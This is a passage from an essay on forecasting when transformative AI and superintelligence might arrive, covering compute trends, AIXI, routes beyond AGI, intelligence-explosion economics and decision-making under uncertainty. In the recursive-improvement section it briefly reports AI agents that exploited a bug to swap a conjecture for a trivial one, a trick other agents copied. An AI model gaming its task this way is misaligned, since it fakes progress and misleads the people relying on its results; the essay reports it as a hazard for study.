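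Lead times are almost no help in forecasting ten years ahead, where the main question is when growth will slow. If the four companies' capital spending kept rising by 77% a year, it would exceed $200 trillion by 2036, far more than the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can feasibly continue until 2030. It lists the most likely causes of a departure from these trends as a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

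*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that repeating the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. If the largest run keeps growing by 4x a year for ten years, it becomes a million times larger. If growth slows by the forecast factor after three years, it becomes only about a thousand times larger. The two cases differ by three orders of magnitude in physical computation, before counting uncertainty about algorithms. That is still much less than the seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's medians for the short and long horizons.

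## What changes when the target is superintelligence?

Forecasts of available chips and power are the same whether developers want human-level AI or something far beyond it, but the compute needed for superintelligence is much harder to estimate. The brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible, and Cotra could estimate its computation at around 10^15 FLOP/s. Nobody has observed a single mind that outperforms a whole research field on every subject, so forecasters have nothing comparable to measure for superintelligence.

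The target is also less settled. Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, because a group with better tools might build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. They also consider defining an AI as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to its performance. This standard could be much harder to meet, since people who use AI may keep contributing something long after it has overtaken them. Nobody knows how many orders of magnitude of computation separate the two definitions.

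### Why the theory of universal intelligence gives no figure

There is a mathematical theory of the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two co-authors of the DeepMind report, define an agent's intelligence as its performance across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones:

intelligence of π = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

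In this formula, π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, updates the probability of each as it observes more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will finish.

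Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps, which takes about t × 2^l operations per action. With programs of up to 200 bits, the length of 25 characters of text, each action takes more than 10^60 operations. This is a true upper bound of the kind Karnofsky describes, but it exceeds Cotra's figure for the whole of evolution by 19 orders of magnitude.

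Practical systems would use approximations that need less compute, and the theory doesn't predict how good those can be. Genewein and colleagues point to a result about data compression, which is closely related to prediction. It shows that, in general, the only way to learn how well shorter programs can approximate some data is to run them. They also don't say what score would count as superintelligent. AIXI therefore provides an upper limit on an agent's intelligence, but no estimate of the compute needed to reach any level below it.

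### Four routes from AGI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. The most familiar is to keep scaling up models, data and computation. If natural text runs out, developers will depend on data that AI systems generate, and models that train naively on their own output can get worse. But DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by using search to find better moves than it would have picked immediately, then learning from them. Scaling is the only route with a historical record that forecasters can fit a curve to. They can use that record to forecast computation, but many benchmarks stop being informative around human level, so it contains little evidence about abilities far above that.

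A paradigm shift would depend on a new idea, and ideas are the hardest resource to forecast. Such a shift might greatly reduce the need for data or energy, for instance by moving to analog chips. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to put more effort into new paradigms if scaling reaches a ceiling. A shortage of data or chips could therefore delay progress through scaling but bring a paradigm shift sooner.

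Superintelligence might also emerge from a large group of AGIs working together, as a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. The main resource would be computation to run the copies, and this route's needs are the easiest of the four to estimate. Suppose one copy matches one expert and runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100. If the copies worked only human hours, a developer would need 300,000 H100-equivalents to do ten years' work by 30,000 experts in one year. Meta's Prometheus site had more than twice that in May 2026. Using Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain instead of 10^15 FLOP/s, the developer would need between 3,000 and 30 million H100-equivalents.

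This calculation leaves out the resources needed to create an AI as good as an expert, and estimating those is most of the original problem. It also assumes that the copies cooperate perfectly. Human groups gain a lot from combining different specialists, but thirty thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of nearly identical models would gain from working together.

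In the last route, recursive improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems. They could write better code and designs, produce data to train their successors, or divide work more efficiently. Progress would then depend on computation for experiments and on reliable ways to tell whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues describe a group of AI agents that was trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. An improvement process that rewards such results would stop producing useful improvements. There is no earlier case of recursive improvement from which to estimate its speed. Progress could be explosive or slow to a halt early on.

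### How little computation might be enough?

Some people think the compute requirement could be tiny, even for AI far above human level. Yudkowsky thinks a good enough designer could manage with less computation than the brain uses, partly because exact operations can imitate noisy ones with little computation, while noisy neurons need many synapses to compute one exact sum. He has also suggested that with full knowledge of how minds work, someone might run an AI on a home computer from 1995. Such a machine performed at most about 10^8 operations a second, a ten-millionth of Cotra's figure for the brain.

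Yudkowsky's reasons make it likely that a perfect design would need less computation than the brain, but they don't establish whether it would need ten times less or ten million times less.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, thinks that the human cortex learns with a fairly simple, general-purpose algorithm, and that researchers may eventually discover it or an equivalent. An AI built this way could learn from roughly as much experience as a person gets, instead of trillions of words. By Cotra's figures, a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak could perform that much computation in a month, and Grok 4's training run used 500 times as much. Byrnes also expects that getting from such an AI to superintelligence would take little further research.

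If he is right, developers have had enough computation for years and lack only the method. The date then depends on when somebody finds it, and a forecast of chip production is almost no help in predicting that. His argument is open to the same doubts as Cotra's lifetime anchor, since evolution may have already built a lot of knowledge into a newborn's brain. We still know from the brain that learning from so little experience is possible, but not how hard the algorithm is to find.

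### What could keep the requirement high?

A design that needs little compute to run may still take a lot of compute to discover. If an AGI could run on a laptop, but researchers needed 10^29 FLOP of experiments to work out how to build it, then 10^29 FLOP is the relevant requirement for the first one. Arguments based on how efficiently a finished mind runs leave out the compute needed to discover its design.

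Genewein and colleagues discuss several reasons why it might stay high. Even AI researchers that think at superhuman speed have to wait for experiments to finish. Better chips require factories, and a new theory in biology requires tests on organisms that grow at their own pace. Alexander Lerchner, one of the co-authors, also proposes an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but with only science from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If a superintelligence has to form new concepts from raw observations and check them against the world, its progress may be limited to the pace of laboratory science.

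Ideas also tend to get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They don't think this would hold back AIs doing research for long, because a company could run 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips from other work. The extra copies would make up for a shortage of researchers, but not for a shortage of chips to run experiments.

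*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) adds that AI may speed up only some parts of its own development. If training needs two kinds of work that each use half the computation, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total computation falls by only about half. AI is likely to help most with tasks where it can check results quickly, such as making existing code run faster, but such code may have little room left to improve. Progress could therefore speed up only until the remaining work becomes the bottleneck. AI might also become excellent at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at messier tasks for which training data is scarce.

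### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Economists describe this dispute with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, the inputs are research labour L and computation for experiments K. A common formula for the resulting research effort F is

F = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

For illustration, the halves give the two inputs equal weight. Suppose K = L = 1 at first, so that F = 1, and AI then multiplies research labour by a thousand while the stock of chips stays the same.

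| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2.58 | about 330 |

At σ = 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double research effort. When σ is above 1, adding researchers keeps increasing research effort, however few chips there are.

Better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so somebody eventually has to pay for the large test. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) accepts that costly experiments and months of training are obstacles, but argues that AI researchers could find ways around both.

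Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computation per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

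They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Although a FLOP had become cheaper, the largest models had grown so fast that each such experiment cost more. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations therefore support either easy substitution or none at all, depending on what counts as an experiment.

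The data are too weak for us to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used far more computation for research than for final training runs in 2024. If the true ratio stayed constant, an error in its value doesn't matter, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The version based on large experiments is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio implies that the number of these experiments a company could run never changed.

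Other researchers instead estimate the return to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does the research and its efficiency is the only limit, progress speeds up when the return is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. In a reply to a reader, one of them says that their guess about how far software could improve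 before reaching its limits came from interviews, is especially speculative and should have had a much wider range.

Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and try to avoid the problem. They ask how much a better AI model currently adds to research effort, whatever the reason. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Progress would sustain its own acceleration, with no extra people or chips, if

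return to research × 6.5 × added research effort per index point > 1.

The index rises 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, or one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues set the return on research at 1, because algorithms and research inputs had both grown about 3x a year. For AI progress to sustain itself, each index point then has to add at least 15% to research effort. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. Even if this self-reported figure is right, the gain is only 9% a point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though the effect seems to be growing.

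That conclusion depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 10x a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research inputs still grow 3x, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the reported 9%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than before, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

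The newer *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds the question close. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work. In this model, an intelligence explosion therefore requires a return above 1 on each kind of progress. The central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion because the inputs are too uncertain.

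The model's elasticity of 0.61 comes from earlier economic models and describes how well one research task can replace another. The model leaves out computation for experiments, so it doesn't settle the dispute over Whitfill and Wu's estimates. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, 49% is too high.

### A requirement that falls during the forecast

Earlier forecasts could at least assume that people would keep improving methods at a familiar rate. A forecast of superintelligence has to cover a period in which AI may do much of that work. Suppose that superintelligence is ten orders of magnitude away in effective compute, an invented figure, and that growth is 10x a year for the first three years. The date then depends on what happens next:

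| Growth in effective compute after year 3 | Superintelligence in year |
|---|---|
| 3.75x a year (algorithms stop improving) | 15.2 |
| 10x a year (no change) | 10 |
| 1,000x a year | 5.3 |
| 10 billion x a year | 3.7 |

A forecaster looking at data from the first three years would see the same trend in every row. The last two rows correspond to Davidson and Houlden's cases of three and ten years of progress in one year, if a normal year brings a tenfold increase. In a 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the typical superforecaster gave an 8% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the typical expert gave 20%.

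AI might also find a new method that needs less compute than developers already have, as Byrnes's argument allows. The date would then not depend on the size of the original gap.

There may be a floor under such a fall, however. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests that many improvements in algorithms pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

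C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. Once A exceeds T, even perfect algorithms add nothing until developers get more chips. On this model, AI researchers could quickly discover how to build a superintelligence and still have to wait for the data centers. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less restrictive explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have ever larger ones. If chips became scarce, AI researchers could look for methods that suit the chips they have.

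Measurements inside AI companies could distinguish these cases earlier than the overall trend would. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computation and with both. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found almost no public data on the last of these.

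## How do forecasters express what they do not know?

Until companies publish such measurements, forecasters have to estimate quantities they can't observe and the chance that their whole approach is wrong. As Yudkowsky objected, a wide interval doesn't help if the input is irrelevant. It also doesn't help if the model omits something or if the outcome depends on people's decisions.

### Leaving room for a failed argument

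Cotra spread 90% of her probability over several hypotheses and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. Mixing the hypotheses mainly widened her range and had little effect on her median, because the highest and lowest ones roughly cancel out. Astral Codex Ten reports that the dates barely change when using only the hypothesis the blog finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days.

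The remaining 10% covers only the possibility that every anchor is too low, in which case Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. But her argument could also fail because someone finds a method that needs less compute than any of the anchors, or for a reason that nobody has thought of.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more general treatment. When an expert calculates the probability of an event, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may misrepresent the problem, or somebody may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

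P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here is an invented case. A model gives a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2040. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is sound, and would say 15% without it. The forecast is then

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.30.

The 15% is the fallback, the probability the forecaster would give if the argument failed. Any fallback from 0% to 100% would put the answer between 24% and 64%. So a forecaster who gives the model a 60% chance of being right can't use doubts about it to justify a forecast of 5%.

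Allowing for mistakes in the method differs from putting a wide range on an input. Hoffmann and colleagues' very narrow interval for their scaling exponent allowed for noise in the data but not for a bug in their fitting program.

The correction matters most when a model gives an extreme answer. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* uses the example of an election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should be much less confident, because the chance that the model is flawed is far greater than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues apply the idea to calculations of the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a catastrophe.

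Most forecasts of transformative AI are far less extreme, and in the invented case the probability only falls from 40% to 30%. But if the model had given 1%, the same trust in the model and the same fallback would raise the probability to 6.6%. Weighting a model this way therefore has the largest proportional effect on dates to which the model gives almost no probability.

Cotra's long-run forecast changes very little with the probability assumed if her anchors are unsound. Her 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 amounts to combining about 87% if the anchors are sound with zero if they aren't. Raising that zero to 20% would raise the total to only 80%.

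The method's weakness is that forecasters have to use their own judgement to decide both how much to trust the model and what to fall back on if it is wrong. Nobody has a record of a hundred similar models that shows how many were sound. The fallback also has to come from a source other than the model, or it will fail for the same reasons.

### A starting point that needs no design

Tom Davidson, who later built the model of takeoff speeds, proposed one source for such a fallback in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He asked what probability someone should give to AGI if they knew nothing about brains, scaling laws or how a machine might work, but did know when researchers started trying to build AGI, how much effort had gone into it since, and roughly how often ambitious research projects succeed.

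The method treats research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. If the chance of success on the first trial was 1/m, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

1 / (m + n).

Each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, so the chance per trial falls. The chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

k / (m + n + k − 1).

Suppose each calendar year is a trial, starting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. By the end of 2025, all 70 trials had failed. Davidson's central value for m was 300, which gives a 1 in 370 chance of success in the next year and a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance over the next ten years.

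The ten-year chance depends heavily on m. It falls from 5.6% to 0.9% as m rises from 100 to 1,000, the range Davidson considered. Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula, sets m at 2 and gives 12%. But in 1956 it would have given a 99% chance of AGI by 2025, which is far too confident for a research goal of this kind.

The definition of a trial can matter even more. The table below illustrates this with invented growth figures. It keeps m at 300 and sizes each trial so that everything up to 2025 always counts as 70 trials.

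| What the trials measure | Assumed growth over ten years | New trials | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 10 more, after 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | the total so far doubles | 70 | 16% |
| Orders of magnitude in the largest training run | 6 more, after 21 | 20 | 5% |
| FLOP in the largest training run | a millionfold increase | 70 million | almost 100% |

The last two rows describe the same growth in computation. If every FLOP is equally likely to bring success, nearly all the trials are still to come and success is almost certain, but if every tenfold increase is equally likely to bring it, most of the trials are already over. Davidson counted research and computation in proportional steps, such as each 1% increase, reasoning that further progress usually takes more and more effort. After weighing the different ways of counting, he estimated the chance of success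 at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

This method avoids Yudkowsky's and MacIntyre's objections because the forecaster doesn't have to know anything about the invention. But the choice of unit brings back some of the difficulty, because a forecaster who counts trials in computation assumes that computation drives progress, which Yudkowsky disputes.

The method also discards most of the evidence. A year in which AI learns to complete day-long programming tasks and a year without progress both count as one failure and lower the chance for the following year. Davidson's figures are therefore more useful as a fallback for someone who distrusts the detailed models than as a standalone forecast.

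### Ranges for every input

Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the compute that transformative AI would require, but single values for much of the compute supply. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that computing prices would halve every 2.5 years until they had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's economic output. Hobbhahn, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, objected that core inputs were "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time" and that this made the model overconfident.

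A small example shows what a single value can hide. Suppose the gap between supply and requirement is about twelve orders of magnitude, but might be nine or fifteen, and that effective compute might grow by 2x, 3.6x or 10x a year. The years until the supply reaches the requirement are then:

| Growth per year | Gap of 9 orders | Gap of 12 orders | Gap of 15 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 30 | 40 | 50 |
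| 3.6x | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| 10x | 9 | 12 | 15 |

A forecaster who fixes growth at 3.6x and varies only the gap will report a range of 16 to 27 years. Varying growth as well widens the range to 9 to 50 years.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to that range. In this example, knowing that the gap is exactly twelve orders of magnitude would still leave a range of 12 to 40 years, while knowing that growth is 3.6x would narrow it to 16 to 27, so growth is the better input to research first. But changing one input at a time can mislead because the inputs interact. An error of three orders of magnitude in the gap moves the date by three years if growth is 10x and by ten if it is 2x. A formal analysis therefore samples all the inputs at random thousands of times and calculates how much of the spread would disappear if the forecaster knew one of them.

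Cotra informally discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers change them in an interactive version. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal analysis with proper distributions could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input and given more probability to very early dates.

That depends on how wide the distribution would have been. Besides the study of image models, Cotra mentioned commercial software whose solving time on a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months over 21 years. She also cited Christiano's reading of an older study of six areas of computing, in which the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months. The fastest of these rates, 1.9x a year, combined with the 2.8x she expected for physical computation, would have closed a twelve-order gap by about 2037 instead of 2042. A distribution based on her sources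 would have made the 2030s look more likely, but it would still have excluded the 3x a year that researchers later measured. Sensitivity analysis can't reveal that a range is too narrow, because it only shows which of the stated ranges matters most.

Nostalgebraist's main criticism was that the whole model was a wrapper around one assumption, that Moore's law, by which he meant the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. He argued that if computing keeps getting cheaper, enough of it will eventually be available to produce AI by any route, even one as absurd as simulating evolution. This is too strong if taken literally, because Cotra had prices level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, which takes about 50 years at her rate. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that somebody still has to calculate when there will be enough computing.

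Nostalgebraist was right that a model with many parts can depend on one or two of them. Cotra's report has long sections on neurons, genomes and worms, but its largest known error was in its estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. A large model makes its assumptions visible, but readers can mistake the number of parts for the amount of evidence. Sarma and colleagues report a related criticism from the reviewer Jennifer Lin, that people who start with different beliefs about the key inputs may have little reason to change their minds after seeing the calculation.

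### Conditional forecasts

Some uncertainty is about decisions people haven't made yet, such as whether investors will keep paying for larger data centers. A forecaster can give one probability for the case where they keep paying and another for the case where they stop, instead of a single probability that covers both.

Suppose two forecasters both give transformative AI a 50% chance by 2035 if investment keeps growing and 10% if it stalls. One gives continued growth an 80% chance, and the other gives it 40%, so their overall forecasts are 42% and 26%. They disagree only about investment, though a reader who saw only the overall forecasts might think they disagreed about AI. Within a few years, the accounts of the big technology companies will show whose investment forecast was closer.

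Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because officials have made little use of the ordinary kind. An official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking how expected dates would shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

A conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the condition. If investment stalls because AI has disappointed its customers, transformative AI is less likely by 2035 partly because of whatever caused the disappointment. If a government cut investment while the technology was working well, the effect would be different. To guide a decision like that, forecasters have to estimate the effect of the change itself, which requires a view of cause and effect as well as a probability.

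Forecasts can also change the thing they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a schedule for the industry. Gordon Moore said that companies kept to the curve because they knew they would otherwise fall behind. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive early could attract money and talent in the same way, or prompt regulation that delays it. Forecasters can state these reactions in conditional forecasts, but nobody can yet measure them well.

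### Several models, and judgement on top

As another precaution, forecasters can compare models that work in different ways. Genewein and colleagues want researchers to maintain a variety of forecasting models and update them regularly. Sarma and colleagues also want this, plus a public record of each model's inputs so that readers can trace different dates to different assumptions.

Comparing models helps only if they don't share the same errors. Cotra's and Davidson's models differ in structure, but both assumed slow algorithmic progress and therefore underestimated the growth of effective compute. Their agreement on the rate of algorithmic progress was not independent confirmation of it.

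The same caution applies to the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute models. Sarma and colleagues rate this shift as a highly robust signal, along with trends in computation and investment. They rate scaling laws as medium and forecasts of specific dates as low. Language models mostly drafted their review under the researchers' direction. The ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts the date. The independence is questionable, since forecasters read the same news and each other's work. The researchers also warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead forecasters to make the same mistakes.

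Forecasters usually adjust the results of their models too. Sarma and colleagues expect that if AGI is only a few years away, forecasting will resemble quantitative finance. Analysts would run several statistical models on frequently updated data, such as spending, benchmark results and hiring plans, then correct the output using what they know about the context.

Such adjustments let a forecaster account for factors the model leaves out, such as the chance of a war. They also make the forecast harder to test. Suppose a model gives 2035, the forecaster announces 2032, and transformative AI arrives in 2036. The model was closer, but readers can't know this unless the forecaster published both dates. Recording the model's output and the adjustment separately would also show whether a revision, such as Kokotajlo's move from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025, came from new data, a new model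 or a change in judgement.

Testing forecasters on nearer events might show whose adjustments deserve trust. IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which some people and methods were consistently more accurate than others. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The results could determine how much weight each forecaster gets on longer-term questions. It is unknown whether the skill carries over, and the superforecasters' poor forecasts of training costs in the 2022 tournament are a reason for doubt.

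### Are the probabilities too weak to guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think none of this is enough. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to support a probability. An insurer can count how often similar events have happened. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from an accepted theory. Without either, a forecaster can offer a personal judgement, which deserves some weight if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

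They argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have no support from a set of similar past events, an accepted theory, or evidence that anybody is good at forecasting events without precedent. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number that amounts to somebody's intuition isn't such a reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor applied this test to forecasts of extinction, but it is also useful for forecasts of dates. Forecasts of chip and power supply pass it fairly well, since forecasters have decades of data and some of their forecasts have already come true. Forecasts of how much compute transformative AI requires do much worse. Davidson looks for similar events in other research projects, but the comparison is loose. Cotra's anchors are an attempt at a theory, which many researchers reject. To assess judgement,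 Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival, in which experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already answered a similar objection. It compares warnings about AI to those of engineers before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. In risk management, probabilities are often imprecise and disputed, and people have to derive them from experts' qualitative opinions. These probabilities are still the best available when a decision is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

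The last point is sound, because a government that ignores the forecasts still acts as if some dates were more likely than others. The comparison with Challenger is weaker, because the engineers had inspected damaged seals from earlier flights and understood why cold weather might make them fail. That is a large difference, even if *Big Bang, Low Bar* is right to call it one of degree.

The blog Astral Codex Ten argues against critics who treat a forecast's uncertainty as a reason to keep believing that nothing unusual will happen. It calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" and, following Yudkowsky, points out that an uncertain forecast can be wrong in either direction.

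A critic who shows only that a forecast is unreliable gives the forecaster reason to assign more probability to early dates as well as late ones. Suppose a forecaster's median for transformative AI is 20 years away, with an 80% interval from 10 to 40 years, and the probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If a critic persuades the forecaster to widen the interval to between 5 and 80 years while keeping the same median, the chance of arrival within eight years rises from about 5% to about 20%, and so does the chance that it takes more than 50 years.

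The reply works against people who treat uncertainty as evidence for late dates, but it doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that no number, high or low, has enough support to justify a costly policy. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

### Decisions that need less than a date

Many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government could spend $2 billion on experts and laboratories to test AI systems. The testing would prevent $100 billion in losses if transformative AI arrived within ten years, and would be worth nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of arrival within ten years is above 2%, so someone who puts that chance at 2.6% and someone who puts it at 50% should both support it. They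 would disagree about a program that cost $20 billion for the same benefit, because its threshold is 20%.

As the possible loss grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and almost any expense can seem worthwhile. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, and answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the basis for those probabilities. Sarma and colleagues add that precautions have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Premature regulation, for example, may favour large companies over small ones, and nobody can count the inventions it prevents.

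Another approach, minimax regret, uses no probabilities. For each policy and each possible future, the planner calculates the regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for that future. The planner then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses this rule in a model of how a leading AI company should divide its chips among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. A regulator wants more chips for safety research and has to decide whether to take them from customers or from capability research. In Gan's main scenario, the answer depends mostly on what share of the chips could serve customers once capability research is finished. If that share is above 63.5%, taking chips from customers achieves the same reduction in risk with a smaller loss.

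The minimax-regret calculation covers 13 possibilities for how safety research works but none for when AI arrives, so it doesn't provide a rule for unknown arrival dates. The model starts when AI can already automate coding, and assumes that full-speed development from there to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months. Gan also tries periods of 9 and 36 months, and the threshold only moves to about 61%. So the choice of where to take the chips hardly depends on how long the final stage lasts, at least in this scenario. But the model doesn't cover how far away that stage is, or what a government should do before it.

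The rule itself could be applied to dates. In this invented example, the numbers are total losses, including the cost of preparing:

| Policy | AI arrives in 2030 | AI arrives in 2040 | AI arrives in 2060 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Prepare steadily | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Crash program | 40 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

Steady preparation is never more than 20 worse than the best choice, so it wins without anybody estimating the chance of each date. The planner still has to judge which dates are worth including. Suppose somebody adds 2028, when steady preparation would lose 100 and a crash program 40. The largest regret for steady preparation becomes 60, and the crash program wins. The planner must either leave 2028 out, which treats it as impossible, or give it as much influence as any other date.

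Planners can also watch for milestones instead of predicting when they will occur. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. They advise against making the response automatic, because it is hard to say in advance what a milestone will mean. For instance, AI systems have passed professional examinations without any dramatic change in policy. Waiting also works only if a milestone leaves enough time to prepare for what follows.

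Yudkowsky's advice not to count on more than about two years' warning concerns that interval. A planner who accepts this can sort preparations by how long they take. An emergency order that a government could issue within months can wait for a clear sign. But according to Sarma and colleagues, better unemployment insurance and retraining programs take years of legislation and administration. A government that wants them in place therefore has to start before the sign appears.

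Two years is also a forecast, and Yudkowsky gives little evidence for it. It is easier to act on than an arrival date because a planner can compare it with how long each preparation takes, but it doesn't determine how much to spend. If transformative AI is 30 years away, a government that always stays two years from being ready will pay to do so for decades. This hardly matters for cheap preparations, but for expensive ones the government still needs at least a rough probability of when transformative AI will arrive.
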